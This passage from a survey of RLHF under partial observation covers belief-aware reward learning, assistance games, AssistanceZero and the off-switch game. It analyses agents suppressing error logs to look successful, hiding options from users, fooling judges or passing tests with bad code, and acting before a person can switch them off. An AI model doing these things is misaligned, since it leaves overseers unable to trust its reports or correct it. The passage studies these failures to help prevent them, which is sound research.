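The question might even do harm. If consulting the evaluator reassures them enough to raise q to 80%, then asking but skipping the backup looks worth 3.3, which is more than documented work without a question. RLHF would then teach the agent to ask only because asking makes people less suspicious.

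This problem arises only when the evaluator can't check the work. A traveller can see the itinerary, so a travel assistant that asks about stopovers and then books the right flight gets a better rating than one that guesses wrong. Ordinary RLHF can therefore teach the assistant to use the traveller's answer.

### Paying the tax on purpose

Emmons saw overjustification as a trade-off between two things people want, a good result and knowledge of how it came about, rather than as a new danger. He even found it somewhat hopeful, because the training that gives an agent a reason to hide its failures also gives it a reason to reveal its successes.

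The backup example suggests that the tax can be worth accepting. If the agent had no way to show its work, accurate beliefs would lead to an agent that never makes backups, and the true return would be 0.2. With the report available, the return is 3, which is 1 point below an ideal that RLHF wouldn't have delivered anyway. Showing the work remains worthwhile until the report lowers the return by 3.8 points, when the evaluator would do just as well with no backup.

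Filan's argument goes further, because information about today's agent can help in designing the next one. The return for a single task doesn't include that benefit, so a display that counts as overjustification could still be worth having. But the incentive favours flattering information. Emmons described it as a reason to inform people about what the agent is doing well, while a developer looking for faults mostly needs to know what it is doing badly. If the agent reports every success, developers can treat a missing report as a warning, but they can't tell from it what went wrong.

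Showing good work also takes up attention that people could spend on teaching the agent. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their advisor for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student instead went through the work in detail for the whole hour, the advisor would be better informed but the student would get no guidance. This weakens the argument that showing more work helps an agent learn, since an agent that doesn't yet know what people want needs their instructions as well as their approval.

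The content of a display matters more than its length. Filan said that no amount of detail about the exact shade of a robot's arm would improve his feedback, but a single fact about something he had feared might improve it a great deal. If a one-line confirmation that deducted 0.1 points could prove that the backup existed, the evaluator would get 3.9 points instead of 3.

Evaluators can also inspect an agent's work themselves. Emmons proposed investing in tools that let people probe what an agent did on a computer or on the internet, which would require money from developers and time from evaluators. Li and colleagues have a second AI model do the inspection by reading the whole trajectory. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive evaluations based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation.

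Occasional checks would change the backup example. Suppose the evaluator inspects a random 10% of jobs, the agent can't predict which, and training uses the average rating. Silent work then looks worth 0.4 + 3.6q and skipping looks worth 0.2 + 3.6q, so working beats skipping at every level of trust, as it would with any inspection rate above 5%. Silent work also beats the report once q exceeds about 72%. Trust above that level leads the agent to make the backups without reporting them, which makes the trust correct. If each inspection takes 1 point from the evaluator, the evaluator ends up with 3.9 points per job. But inspections don't remove the tax by themselves, because an evaluator whose trust in silent logs is still only 50% will go on getting reports.

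## Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Suppose a robot fetches mugs for someone who watches it on a faulty screen that swaps red and blue. The person wants red mugs. Whenever the robot picks up a red one, the screen shows a blue one and the person objects, so standard RLHF teaches the robot to bring blue mugs. A training procedure that accounted for the fault and the person's trust in the screen could treat each objection to a red mug as an objection to a blue one, and so learn that the person wants red mugs.

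*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Forré, describes a real case from 2017. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it. If the training procedure had accounted for this belief, it could have treated their approval as approval of grasping.

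This kind of correction works only if different outcomes lead to different beliefs. Red and blue mugs still look different on the faulty screen, but the correction would fail if a screen made two colours look the same.

### Outcomes that the evaluator mixes up

Suppose the screen shows red and green mugs as the same brown, while blue mugs look blue. A red mug is worth 4 points to the person, a green one −2 and a blue one 0. When they see brown, they think red and green are equally likely. Lang and colleagues put such beliefs in a matrix B, which has a row for everything the evaluator might see and a column for everything that might have happened:

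| What the screen shows | Red mug | Green mug | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each row by the values of the mugs gives the perceived returns, which are 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 for brown and 0 for blue. A procedure that is given B can infer from the person's choices only that red and green mugs are worth 1 point more than blue ones on average. Values of 4 and −2 fit the feedback, as do −2 and 4 or 100 and −98, because raising one value and lowering the other by the same amount never changes a choice. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes that cancel out in this way for everything the evaluator might see.

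The problem is that red and green always appear in the person's beliefs in the same proportions. If the proportions varied, the feedback could reveal both values. Suppose that in good light the person is 90% sure that a brown mug is red, and prefers it to a blue one by 3.4 points. Writing r and g for the values of red and green mugs, the procedure now has two equations:

0.5r + 0.5g = 1

0.9r + 0.1g = 3.4

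The only solution is r = 4 and g = −2. The person's feedback is enough to determine how much they value each colour, even though they never know for certain which one they are looking at.

### Using the structure of the return

A procedure can also use the fact that a trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits. The matrix Γ (capital gamma) has a row for each trajectory and a column for each state, and each entry counts how often that trajectory visits that state. Multiplying Γ by a list of state rewards gives the return of every trajectory. The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some list of state rewards could produce.

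In the NumPy task from the section on deception, this structure resolves the ambiguity. Part of Γ looks like this, leaving out the start and end states:

| What happened | Python installed | NumPy failed | NumPy installed quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NumPy failed without Python | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Python, then NumPy failed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Python, then the agent stopped | 1 | 0 | 0 |
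| Python, then NumPy quietly | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator can't distinguish the last two rows, but the others are visible. If doing nothing counts as 0, the evaluator's choices imply that a failure without Python is worth −1 and Python followed by a failure is worth 0, so Python alone must be worth 1. If the evaluator thinks a short log has a 10% chance of hiding a quiet success, they value the log at 1.5 points. The procedure can then solve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1x = 1.5 to find that a quiet success is worth 6 points in total, which is correct.

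Theorem 5.2 in the paper by Lang and colleagues describes exactly what remains unknown. If a procedure knows B, a return function G̃ fits all the evaluator's choices as well as the true return G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. The overlap of these two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ, is the ambiguity. A change to the return belongs to it if the evaluator's beliefs always cancel the change out and some list of state rewards could produce it. If zero is the only such change, the feedback determines the return up to a constant, as it does when the evaluator sees everything.

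For the mugs, each trajectory is a single state, so Γ rules nothing out and all of ker B remains. Longer trajectories can help. In one of the paper's examples, two states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, so the evaluator's belief about which one occurred depends on how long it lasted. This is enough to determine the value of both states.

The theorem assumes that the procedure has access to what the evaluator saw. This is realistic when the evaluator reads a log that the software produced, but less so when the evaluator watches events in a room.

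### Belief-aware training on the installation tasks

The CUDA task remains ambiguous even when the procedure is given B. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the evaluator always assigns the same probabilities to these two possibilities. The feedback would be the same if success with suppressed errors were worth a thousand points more and success without suppression were worth correspondingly less, but an agent trained on that return would suppress errors.

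Lang and colleagues trained agents on both tasks with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the procedure knew exactly. They kept the usual loss for fitting choices, but replaced each trajectory's return with the average return the evaluator would expect after seeing the log. This is belief-aware RLHF. The true return of each policy is in brackets:

| Task and evaluator | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
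|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, evaluator 50% sure that a short log hides a failure | Suppresses errors (3) | Suppresses errors (3) | Installs openly (3.5) |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, evaluator 90% sure that a short log hides a failure | Installs openly (−2.5) | Stops after the driver (1) | Stops after the driver (1) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, evaluator 90% sure that a short log hides a success | Stops after Python (1) | Installs quietly (3) | Installs quietly (3) |
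| NumPy, 50% chance of success, evaluator 10% sure that a short log hides a success | Prints the verbose log (2.5) | Installs quietly (3) | Installs quietly (3) |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there too. That leaves the two NumPy cases as evidence for the method.

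The evaluators would not recognise these successes. The sceptical evaluator in the last row still prefers the verbose log to the quiet installation, and the suspicious one in the second row still thinks an agent that stops after installing the driver is probably covering something up. A developer who tested the corrected agents by asking the same evaluators which they preferred would conclude that the correction had made the agents worse.

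Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes produce a worse choice than standard RLHF. In another of the paper's examples, two options look alike and are equally good, and a third, visibly different option is better. To use invented numbers, the first two might be worth 1 point each and the third 2. Standard RLHF chooses the third because the evaluator's ratings happen to be accurate. A belief-aware procedure can infer only that the first two average 1, so it might assign them values of 5 and −3 and choose the one it assigned 5.

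Lang and colleagues suggest looking for ways to choose a safe return function among those that fit, or to act cautiously when several fit. A cautious robot would bring the blue mug, because a brown one might be worth −98, but the person would never get the red mug they wanted.

### When the belief model is slightly wrong

Nobody will know B exactly, so it matters how quickly small errors in it grow. Suppose there are only red and blue mugs, worth 4 and 0, and the room is dim. The person gives probability q to the colour a mug seems to have, and 1 − q to the other. A mug that looks red then has a perceived return of 4q, and one that looks blue has 4(1 − q). The perceived gap is therefore 4(2q − 1), and the procedure divides it by 2q − 1 to recover the true gap.

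If q is 75%, the perceived gap is 2. Correcting with a value of 80% would give an estimate of 3.3 for the true gap, which is 4, and this error does little harm. But if q is 51%, the perceived gap is only 0.08. Correcting with 52% then gives an estimate of 2, and correcting with 49% gives −4, so the robot would bring blue mugs. Standard RLHF would have ranked the colours correctly in all these cases.

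Theorem 5.4 generalises the reassuring part of this example. If the ambiguity is zero and the error in the assumed belief matrix is at most ρ, for small enough ρ, then the inferred return G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where the double bars measure the overall size of a list of returns. Q is a number that depends on B and Γ but not on ρ, so halving the limit on the error in the beliefs halves the limit on the error in the return. The expected return of every policy obeys the same limit. However, Q is very large when the evaluator can barely distinguish outcomes with different values, as in the 51% case. The theorem doesn't cover tasks with any remaining ambiguity, such as installing CUDA.

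### Beliefs about features

The matrix B for the CUDA task has only five rows and eight columns. But a real log may run to thousands of lines, and no evaluator assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, broader properties that people care about, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its value to the evaluator. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but it uses the features they believe are present.

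If an evaluator reviews several programs and never notices a security flaw, their ratings contain no information about how much they dislike such flaws, and a return function that rewards flaws would fit the ratings perfectly. If they then review a program with an obvious flaw and give it −15 points, when a valid program gets 5, the flaw must be worth −20. When the procedure has information that another program contains a flaw the evaluator missed, it can use this value to correct that program's rating from 5 to −15.

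Recovering the return requires the evaluator to sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters to them, but not to judge every case correctly. More precisely, the ambiguity disappears if every trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believes in at some point.

Lang and Forré also asked when a developer doesn't need the evaluator's exact features. In their terms, one belief model "covers" another if it allows every pairing of a true return with a set of ratings that the other allows. They proved that if a model covers the evaluator's real one and leaves no ambiguity itself, any return that fits the feedback under that model is the true return.

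A more flexible model can cover more possibilities, but it can also create ambiguity. For example, suppose a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button when the hand is over it. The evaluator watches from below, so they can tell whether the hand is on the left or right, but not whether it is at the top or bottom. A model that allows a different reward for every position is ambiguous, because the evaluator always considers mirror-image positions equally likely. Requiring mirror-image positions to have the same reward removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers an evaluator who doesn't care which way up the grid is.

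To build such a model for real evaluators, Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained neural networks. One network would read only what the evaluator saw, and the developer would train a simple formula to predict the evaluator's ratings from that network's internal activity. The developer would then apply the same formula to a network that reads the whole trajectory. If the only problem is that the evaluator's view lacks information, the same network could play both roles, because it can't infer that information either. The only change to standard RLHF would then be to hide the unseen part of each trajectory during reward model training.

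When the evaluator sees everything but misunderstands some of it, the first network has to share the misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using a version from earlier in its training, before it became more capable than people. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, which they did not test. The network may predict a person's mistaken answer while still representing the truth internally. A formula fitted to that internal activity would then attribute the rating to the wrong features.

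### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Evaluators also have beliefs about the agent's abilities, and these can affect their judgments even when they see everything that happened. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training produces a car that sometimes swerves, it could drive off the cliff by following this preference.

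They model such an evaluator by replacing the return in the Bradley–Terry formula with the sum of each action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the evaluator expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as they imagine it would. V(s) is the return they expect if it behaves that way from s onward. Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car handles it and −1 if it doesn't, and the inland road is worth 0. An evaluator who thinks the car will handle the cliff road 80% of the time values it at 0.6 and chooses it. If the trained car handles it only 30% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.4.

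In this theory, an evaluator's ideal beliefs are those that lead to the best trained policy. Dandekar and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions including error-free choices, an evaluator who misjudges an action's value by δ lowers the return by at most δ/(1 − γ) compared with ideal beliefs. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 point can lower the return by up to 10 points.

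One test of the idea used a small grid with cliffs and agents that sometimes moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, a simulated evaluator who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while one who thought half its moves were random produced 3.47. When half the moves were random, an evaluator who knew this produced −7.36, while one who assumed perfect control produced −8.45. Accurate beliefs gave the highest return at three of the four levels of randomness tested. At the other level, where 10% of moves were random, the evaluator who assumed perfect control did best.

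In one study, people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated car, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, and only answers they gave with very high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group that saw no video beforehand did not differ significantly from either.

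The crash video may also have made people more concerned about safety in general. Dandekar and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by asking participants which skills the car should learn. The language model GPT-4 rated the answers, and its ratings suggested that the crash group had less confidence in the car. Still, the study is stronger evidence that a short video can change preferences than that the video does so only by changing beliefs about the car.

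A preference for slow driving may mean that someone values safety highly or that they think this car drives badly, which makes it hard to infer their goals. If a developer later improves the car, someone who doubted its driving would want it to go faster, but someone who values safety highly might not.

### Where a belief model could come from

A procedure can't learn the evaluator's beliefs from the same choices alone. In the mug example, a 1-point preference for brown over blue fits someone who thinks red and green are equally likely and values red at 4 and green at −2. It fits equally well with someone who gives red a 25% chance and values red at 10 and green at −2. This is another version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone doesn't separate goals from errors.

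Several researchers have tried to separate people's goals from their beliefs by adding assumptions. According to Dandekar and colleagues, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer a person's goals together with their beliefs about how the environment responds to actions, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024) aim to separate goals from such beliefs, which may be wrong. A developer could also collect separate evidence about beliefs, for example by asking evaluators what they think happened in cases where the answer is on record.

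This work is still far from producing a usable belief model for real evaluators. The successful experiment by Lang and colleagues gave the procedure a perfect belief matrix for a single simulated person. Real evaluators differ from one another, and if one short video can change their preferences, a model of their beliefs could go out of date during a day's work. If the model also wrongly implied that evaluators undervalue some kind of behaviour, the corrected scores for that behaviour would be too high, and training would teach the policy to produce more of it.

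### Helping evaluators see more

The alternative is to let the evaluator see more. In the CUDA task, the agent still suppressed errors in one case, even with perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. If the log also printed the agent's commands, the evaluator could see whether it had suppressed anything and would always know what had happened. Standard RLHF would then find the best policy without a model of the evaluator's beliefs.

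*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general reason to prefer this approach. A verdict that depends only on what an evaluator perceives must be the same for any two cases the evaluator can't tell apart. Testing the AI harder doesn't raise this limit, but using an evaluator who can tell more cases apart does. Adding a monitor helps only if it distinguishes cases that no existing monitor can. The CUDA evaluator would therefore gain nothing from a longer log of successful steps, but a single line showing the command would be enough.

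Dandekar and colleagues likewise recommend correcting evaluators' beliefs about the agent directly. Developers could tell evaluators about the agent's known limitations, or show them examples of its current behaviour before they judge it. The examples have to be representative, because a developer could otherwise manipulate the ratings by choosing examples that hide failures.

Better tools can't always close the gap, because inspection takes time and people may not understand everything a very capable system does, even if they can see it all. Lang and colleagues want evaluators to be able to question the agent about what it did, but eliciting a model's knowledge is an unsolved problem. A later section covers an impossibility theorem about honest answers.

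The two approaches work best together. In the example with security flaws, experts could audit a small share of the programs and point out the flaws to the evaluator. That would be enough to learn how much the evaluator dislikes the flaws, and the procedure could apply this value to the unaudited programs. It would still need a reliable way to detect flaws in those programs, and a good enough model of the evaluator to identify which ones the evaluator had missed.

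## Agents that treat the human's goal as unknown

In an assistance game, unlike in standard RLHF, the agent's task is to serve a person's true goal without being told what it is. The person acts alongside the agent as well as judging it, and everything they do is evidence about the goal.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its standard form. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their actions, and the paper identifies two problems with building a helper this way. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee in the morning and adopted their goal would try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who just made coffee efficiently would teach the robot poorly, because they would never show it where the spare supplies are.

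### A shared goal that only the human knows

The goal is represented by a quantity called θ (theta). At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that the human and the agent both know, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both choose actions, see what the other did, and earn the same reward, which depends on θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world and the agent's belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each possible goal.

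In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

To simplify, suppose that θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and that the person chooses with Boltzmann probabilities, with β equal to 1. If θ is 0.2, two staples are worth 1.6, one of each is worth 1 and two paperclips are worth 0.4. The robot can then work out how likely each choice is under each goal:

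| What the person makes | Probability if θ is 0.2 | Probability if θ is 0.8 | Robot's belief afterwards that θ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| One of each | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Two paperclips | 16% | 54% | 23% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For two staples, it is

(0.5 × 0.54) / (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.16) = 0.77

The average value of θ under this belief is about 0.34, so 90 staples are worth about 59.5 points on average. Making 50 of each item is worth 50 points whatever θ is, so the robot now makes 90 staples. Before the person's choice, 90 of either item was worth only 45 points on average, so the robot would have made 50 of each.

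This gives the person a reason to teach. In the original version of the example, θ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the robot assumes the person makes whatever they like best. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to this person, slightly more than one of each, which is worth 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it will conclude θ is below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 points at first but gains them 4.1 from what the robot makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although someone working alone would do so only at exactly one half.

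They also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid from demonstrations, using 500 different goals. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. A demonstrator trying to teach the robot also visited other valuable areas, and the robot then lost less reward working alone than it did after watching the expert.

The agent has a similar reason to ask. In the simplified example, the robot earns 50 points if it acts without information. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it makes 90 of the right item, worth 72 points. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 22 points' worth of the person's time.

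### Asking when it matters

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues (2020) compared assistance games with methods that, like standard RLHF, learn the reward first. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, so it can choose when to ask the human a question and what to do in the meantime.

In one example, a robot making an apple pie may find worms in the apples, and it doesn't know whether its owner would want wormy apples in the compost. If the robot must do all its learning before it starts, it has to ask about worms every time or risk guessing wrong. An assistance agent waits to ask until it finds a worm. If one batch in five has worms, it asks a fifth as many questions and never has to guess.

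In another example, the owner is out and the robot doesn't know which pie filling she wants. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until she comes home. This plan makes sense only for an agent that expects to learn more later.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) isolates the motive for keeping options open. In its game, the agent can learn nothing about the goal until a set time, when the human reveals it completely. Suppose the agent finds a pile of old notes. Throwing them away gains 1 point if they are rubbish but loses 20 if the owner needs them, and there is a 10% chance that she does. Doing so now is worth −1.1 points on average, while waiting for her to say whether she needs them is worth 0.9, if the delay does no harm.

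An agent can also make the person's behaviour more informative by changing the environment they act in. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) studied a maze in which a person walks to a target while the agent, which doesn't know where the target is, chooses which doors to unlock. One route may fit many possible targets, but the person's routes through several layouts rule most of them out. In their experiments, an agent that chose layouts to narrow down the possibilities estimated the reward much better than one that watched the person in a fixed maze.

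### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

These examples are tiny. Until recently, nearly all the assistance games that researchers had solved were also tiny, and most had about ten possible goals. Planning under uncertainty becomes very hard as the number of goals grows, and the agent also needs a model of how people behave.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, following a blueprint that only the person can see. Both can move around a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, place blocks and break them. Their shared score rises by 1 each time placing or breaking a block brings the building closer to the blueprint, and falls by 1 each time it takes the building further away.

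If the assistant places a block with probability p of being right, it expects to gain 2p − 1 points, which is positive only when p is above one half. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It could easily build a house when it knew the blueprint, but was almost no help when it didn't. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so the clearest signal from the score was to place none. The score was also noisy, because it included points from the human's actions and because even a sensible guess sometimes lost a point. PPO had to use this score alone to learn both how to predict the house and how to act on its predictions.

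Scoring the assistant only on its own actions, with an extra training signal for placing the right blocks, helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that scoring it this way could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can take the action itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search needs to know what will happen after each move and how much it is worth. In the building game both depend on the hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to make two extra predictions from the history of the game:

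- which type of block the blueprint has at each position
- what the human will do next

The right answers are available during training, so these predictions are much easier to learn than a policy based only on a noisy score. The search then uses the predictions to compare possible moves.

The results below are averages over 1,000 test games with houses that the assistant had not seen in training. The "human" was a network trained to imitate people:

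| Assistant | Human model's block actions | Share of the house built by the assistant | Share of the house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | 71% |
| PPO, first version | 203 | 0% | 72% |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 7% | 74% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% | 80% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage didn't come merely from computing longer before each move. A version without memory didn't help the person, which makes sense because the clues to the blueprint are in the person's earlier moves.

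Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human, some of them based on recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real actions badly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

Sixteen people each built a house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a baseline assistant and with an expert human player. The baseline had learned first to predict builders' actions and then to imitate a human assistant, much like a language model's two stages of training before RLHF. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the baseline's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with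 AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks and it removed others like them.

The study didn't include an assistant trained with full RLHF because, Laidlaw and colleagues explain, people would struggle to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left was better than stepping up. The results are good evidence that an assistance game can beat imitation in a fairly complex task, but they don't show how it compares with RLHF.

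### Why deception stops paying

Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true goal instead of human feedback. This is true in their building game, where the simulator compares the building with the blueprint, so a wall that only fooled the person would earn no reward.

Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give a version of the CUDA installation in which the agent reveals errors instead of hiding them. The installation succeeds half the time, and the machine keeps no log unless the agent switches logging on first. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and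 gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only if the installation succeeded, and gets 0.5 on average. The agent shares the person's reward, so its best choice is to switch logging on.

Outside a simulator, however, nobody has a blueprint of the user's goal. To train a language model this way, Laidlaw and colleagues propose writing descriptions of many tasks. One language model would play a user who wants a task done, and another would judge from the description whether the assistant did it. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge or passing the tests with bad code. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that this training would reduce the incentive to deceive.

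An agent could instead infer the goal from a real person's behaviour while it works. It would then have no judge to fool, but its inferences could be no better than its model of how people act on their goals.

### When the model of the person is wrong

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) shows how an assistant can fail when it misunderstands the person it is helping. In the paper's game, a person repeatedly asks for one of several options, and the assistant decides which one they get. The assistant sees the person's requests but not how much the person enjoys each result.

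Suppose someone has a favourite restaurant worth 0.5 points a visit. A new one would succeed 70% of the time, for an average of 0.7 points, but the first visit goes badly and they don't ask for it again. An assistant that assumes people already know what they like will conclude that they prefer the old restaurant and keep booking it. The person never makes a request that would correct this mistake, so they lose an average of 0.2 points per visit indefinitely. Chan and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever such an assistant helps someone who always picks what has gone best so far.

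An assistant that knows the person is still learning would book the new restaurant a few more times. If the person most often requests whatever has gone best so far, the assistant can have them try every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise give them what they request most. The average shortfall then shrinks to zero.

People who choose best on their own aren't always the easiest for an assistant to help. Someone who asks for the same option after a good result and a different one after a bad result will never stop returning to bad options, but each new request shows whether the last result was good. If every result is either good or bad, an assistant that knows the person follows this rule can do as well as if it had seen the results.

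Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, so the agent can't learn the whole model from the person's behaviour alone. An agent with a wrong model may also become more confident as it collects evidence, and so be less likely to ask.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a human and an assistant who play the same game many times, with a goal that may change between rounds. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, and measure how far the two fall short of the best pair of policies they could have used in hindsight.

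### Hiding things for the person's benefit

Even an assistant that shares a person's goal perfectly may have a reason to limit what that person sees. Emmons and colleagues define "observation interference" as taking one action when another would have had the same effects but given the person more information. They found three reasons for an assistant to do this.

The assistant may know something that it can communicate only by changing what the person sees. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can tell which are compatible with the other software. If it can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person can then pick any version on the list and it will work.

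Each deletion removes information, but the shortened list is informative to someone who knows how the assistant edits it. Emmons and colleagues proved that every assistance game has a best pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere, when interference is judged by its whole policy rather than by single actions. They also proved that the assistant never needs to delete anything if it can tell the person what it knows, or if it knows nothing the person doesn't.

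The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics chips, but only slightly about the brand of processor. If both computers are built around ordinary processors, their choice reveals only the slight preference. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, their choice reveals the strong preference, which helps the assistant schedule later jobs. Most people would call this a trick, even though it serves the person's goal. The assistant doesn't need to do it if the two can exchange messages freely.

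The last reason is that people make mistakes. In an example about choosing between two settings for a command, the better setting is worth either 1 point or 7 points, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so the person expects it to be worth 4. If they choose with Boltzmann probabilities and β is 1, the average results are:

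- with the summary, 4 × σ(4) = 3.93
- with the manual, ½ × 1 × σ(1) + ½ × 7 × σ(7) = 3.86

The person does slightly better with the summary, even though it gives less information than the manual. When the manual shows that only 1 point is at stake, they pick the wrong setting 27% of the time, compared with 2% after reading the summary. The summary is better only for fairly careful people, with β above about 0.77. Less careful people often make mistakes even when 7 points are at stake, and the manual helps them most in those cases.

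Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. The person could see one attribute of each product, and the assistant could see another attribute of some of them. The assistant could communicate only by hiding products. When it had no information of its own, hiding anything made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the person knew about it. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for them.

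Emmons and colleagues avoid calling these cases deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But real users rarely know that policy, and real assistants may not share their users' goals exactly. A user who sees a shortened list can't tell whether the assistant left out the versions that wouldn't work or the ones that would have exposed its mistakes. This kind of interference can occur even when the agent gains nothing from looking good, unlike deceptive inflation, which makes the agent look better than it is.

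### Deferring to the off switch

Uncertainty about the goal also gives an agent a reason to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in a 2017 model called the off-switch game. The agent can take some action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4 points to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and switching off is always worth 0. Waiting is worth 2 on average, because the human will allow the action only if it is good. If the agent knew the value of the action, it would gain nothing by waiting.

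This argument assumes that the human knows everything the agent does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person may do better by not waiting. In their example, an agent has written some code to delete files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the agent knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

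| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| System 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| System 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the person learns nothing from being asked. On system 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so they stop it. On system 2.0 it is worth 2, so they allow it. The average result is 1 point.

The agent does best by running older code immediately and waiting only when the code is newer. Running older code is worth 1 on average, and it does little damage when it fails. When the agent waits, the person can tell that the code is newer, so they let it run on system 2.0 and stop it on 1.0. This plan raises the average result to 1.75, but half the time the person never gets a chance to stop the agent.

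An obvious remedy is to give the person more information, but this can make the agent wait less. In another version of the example there are three equally likely systems and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
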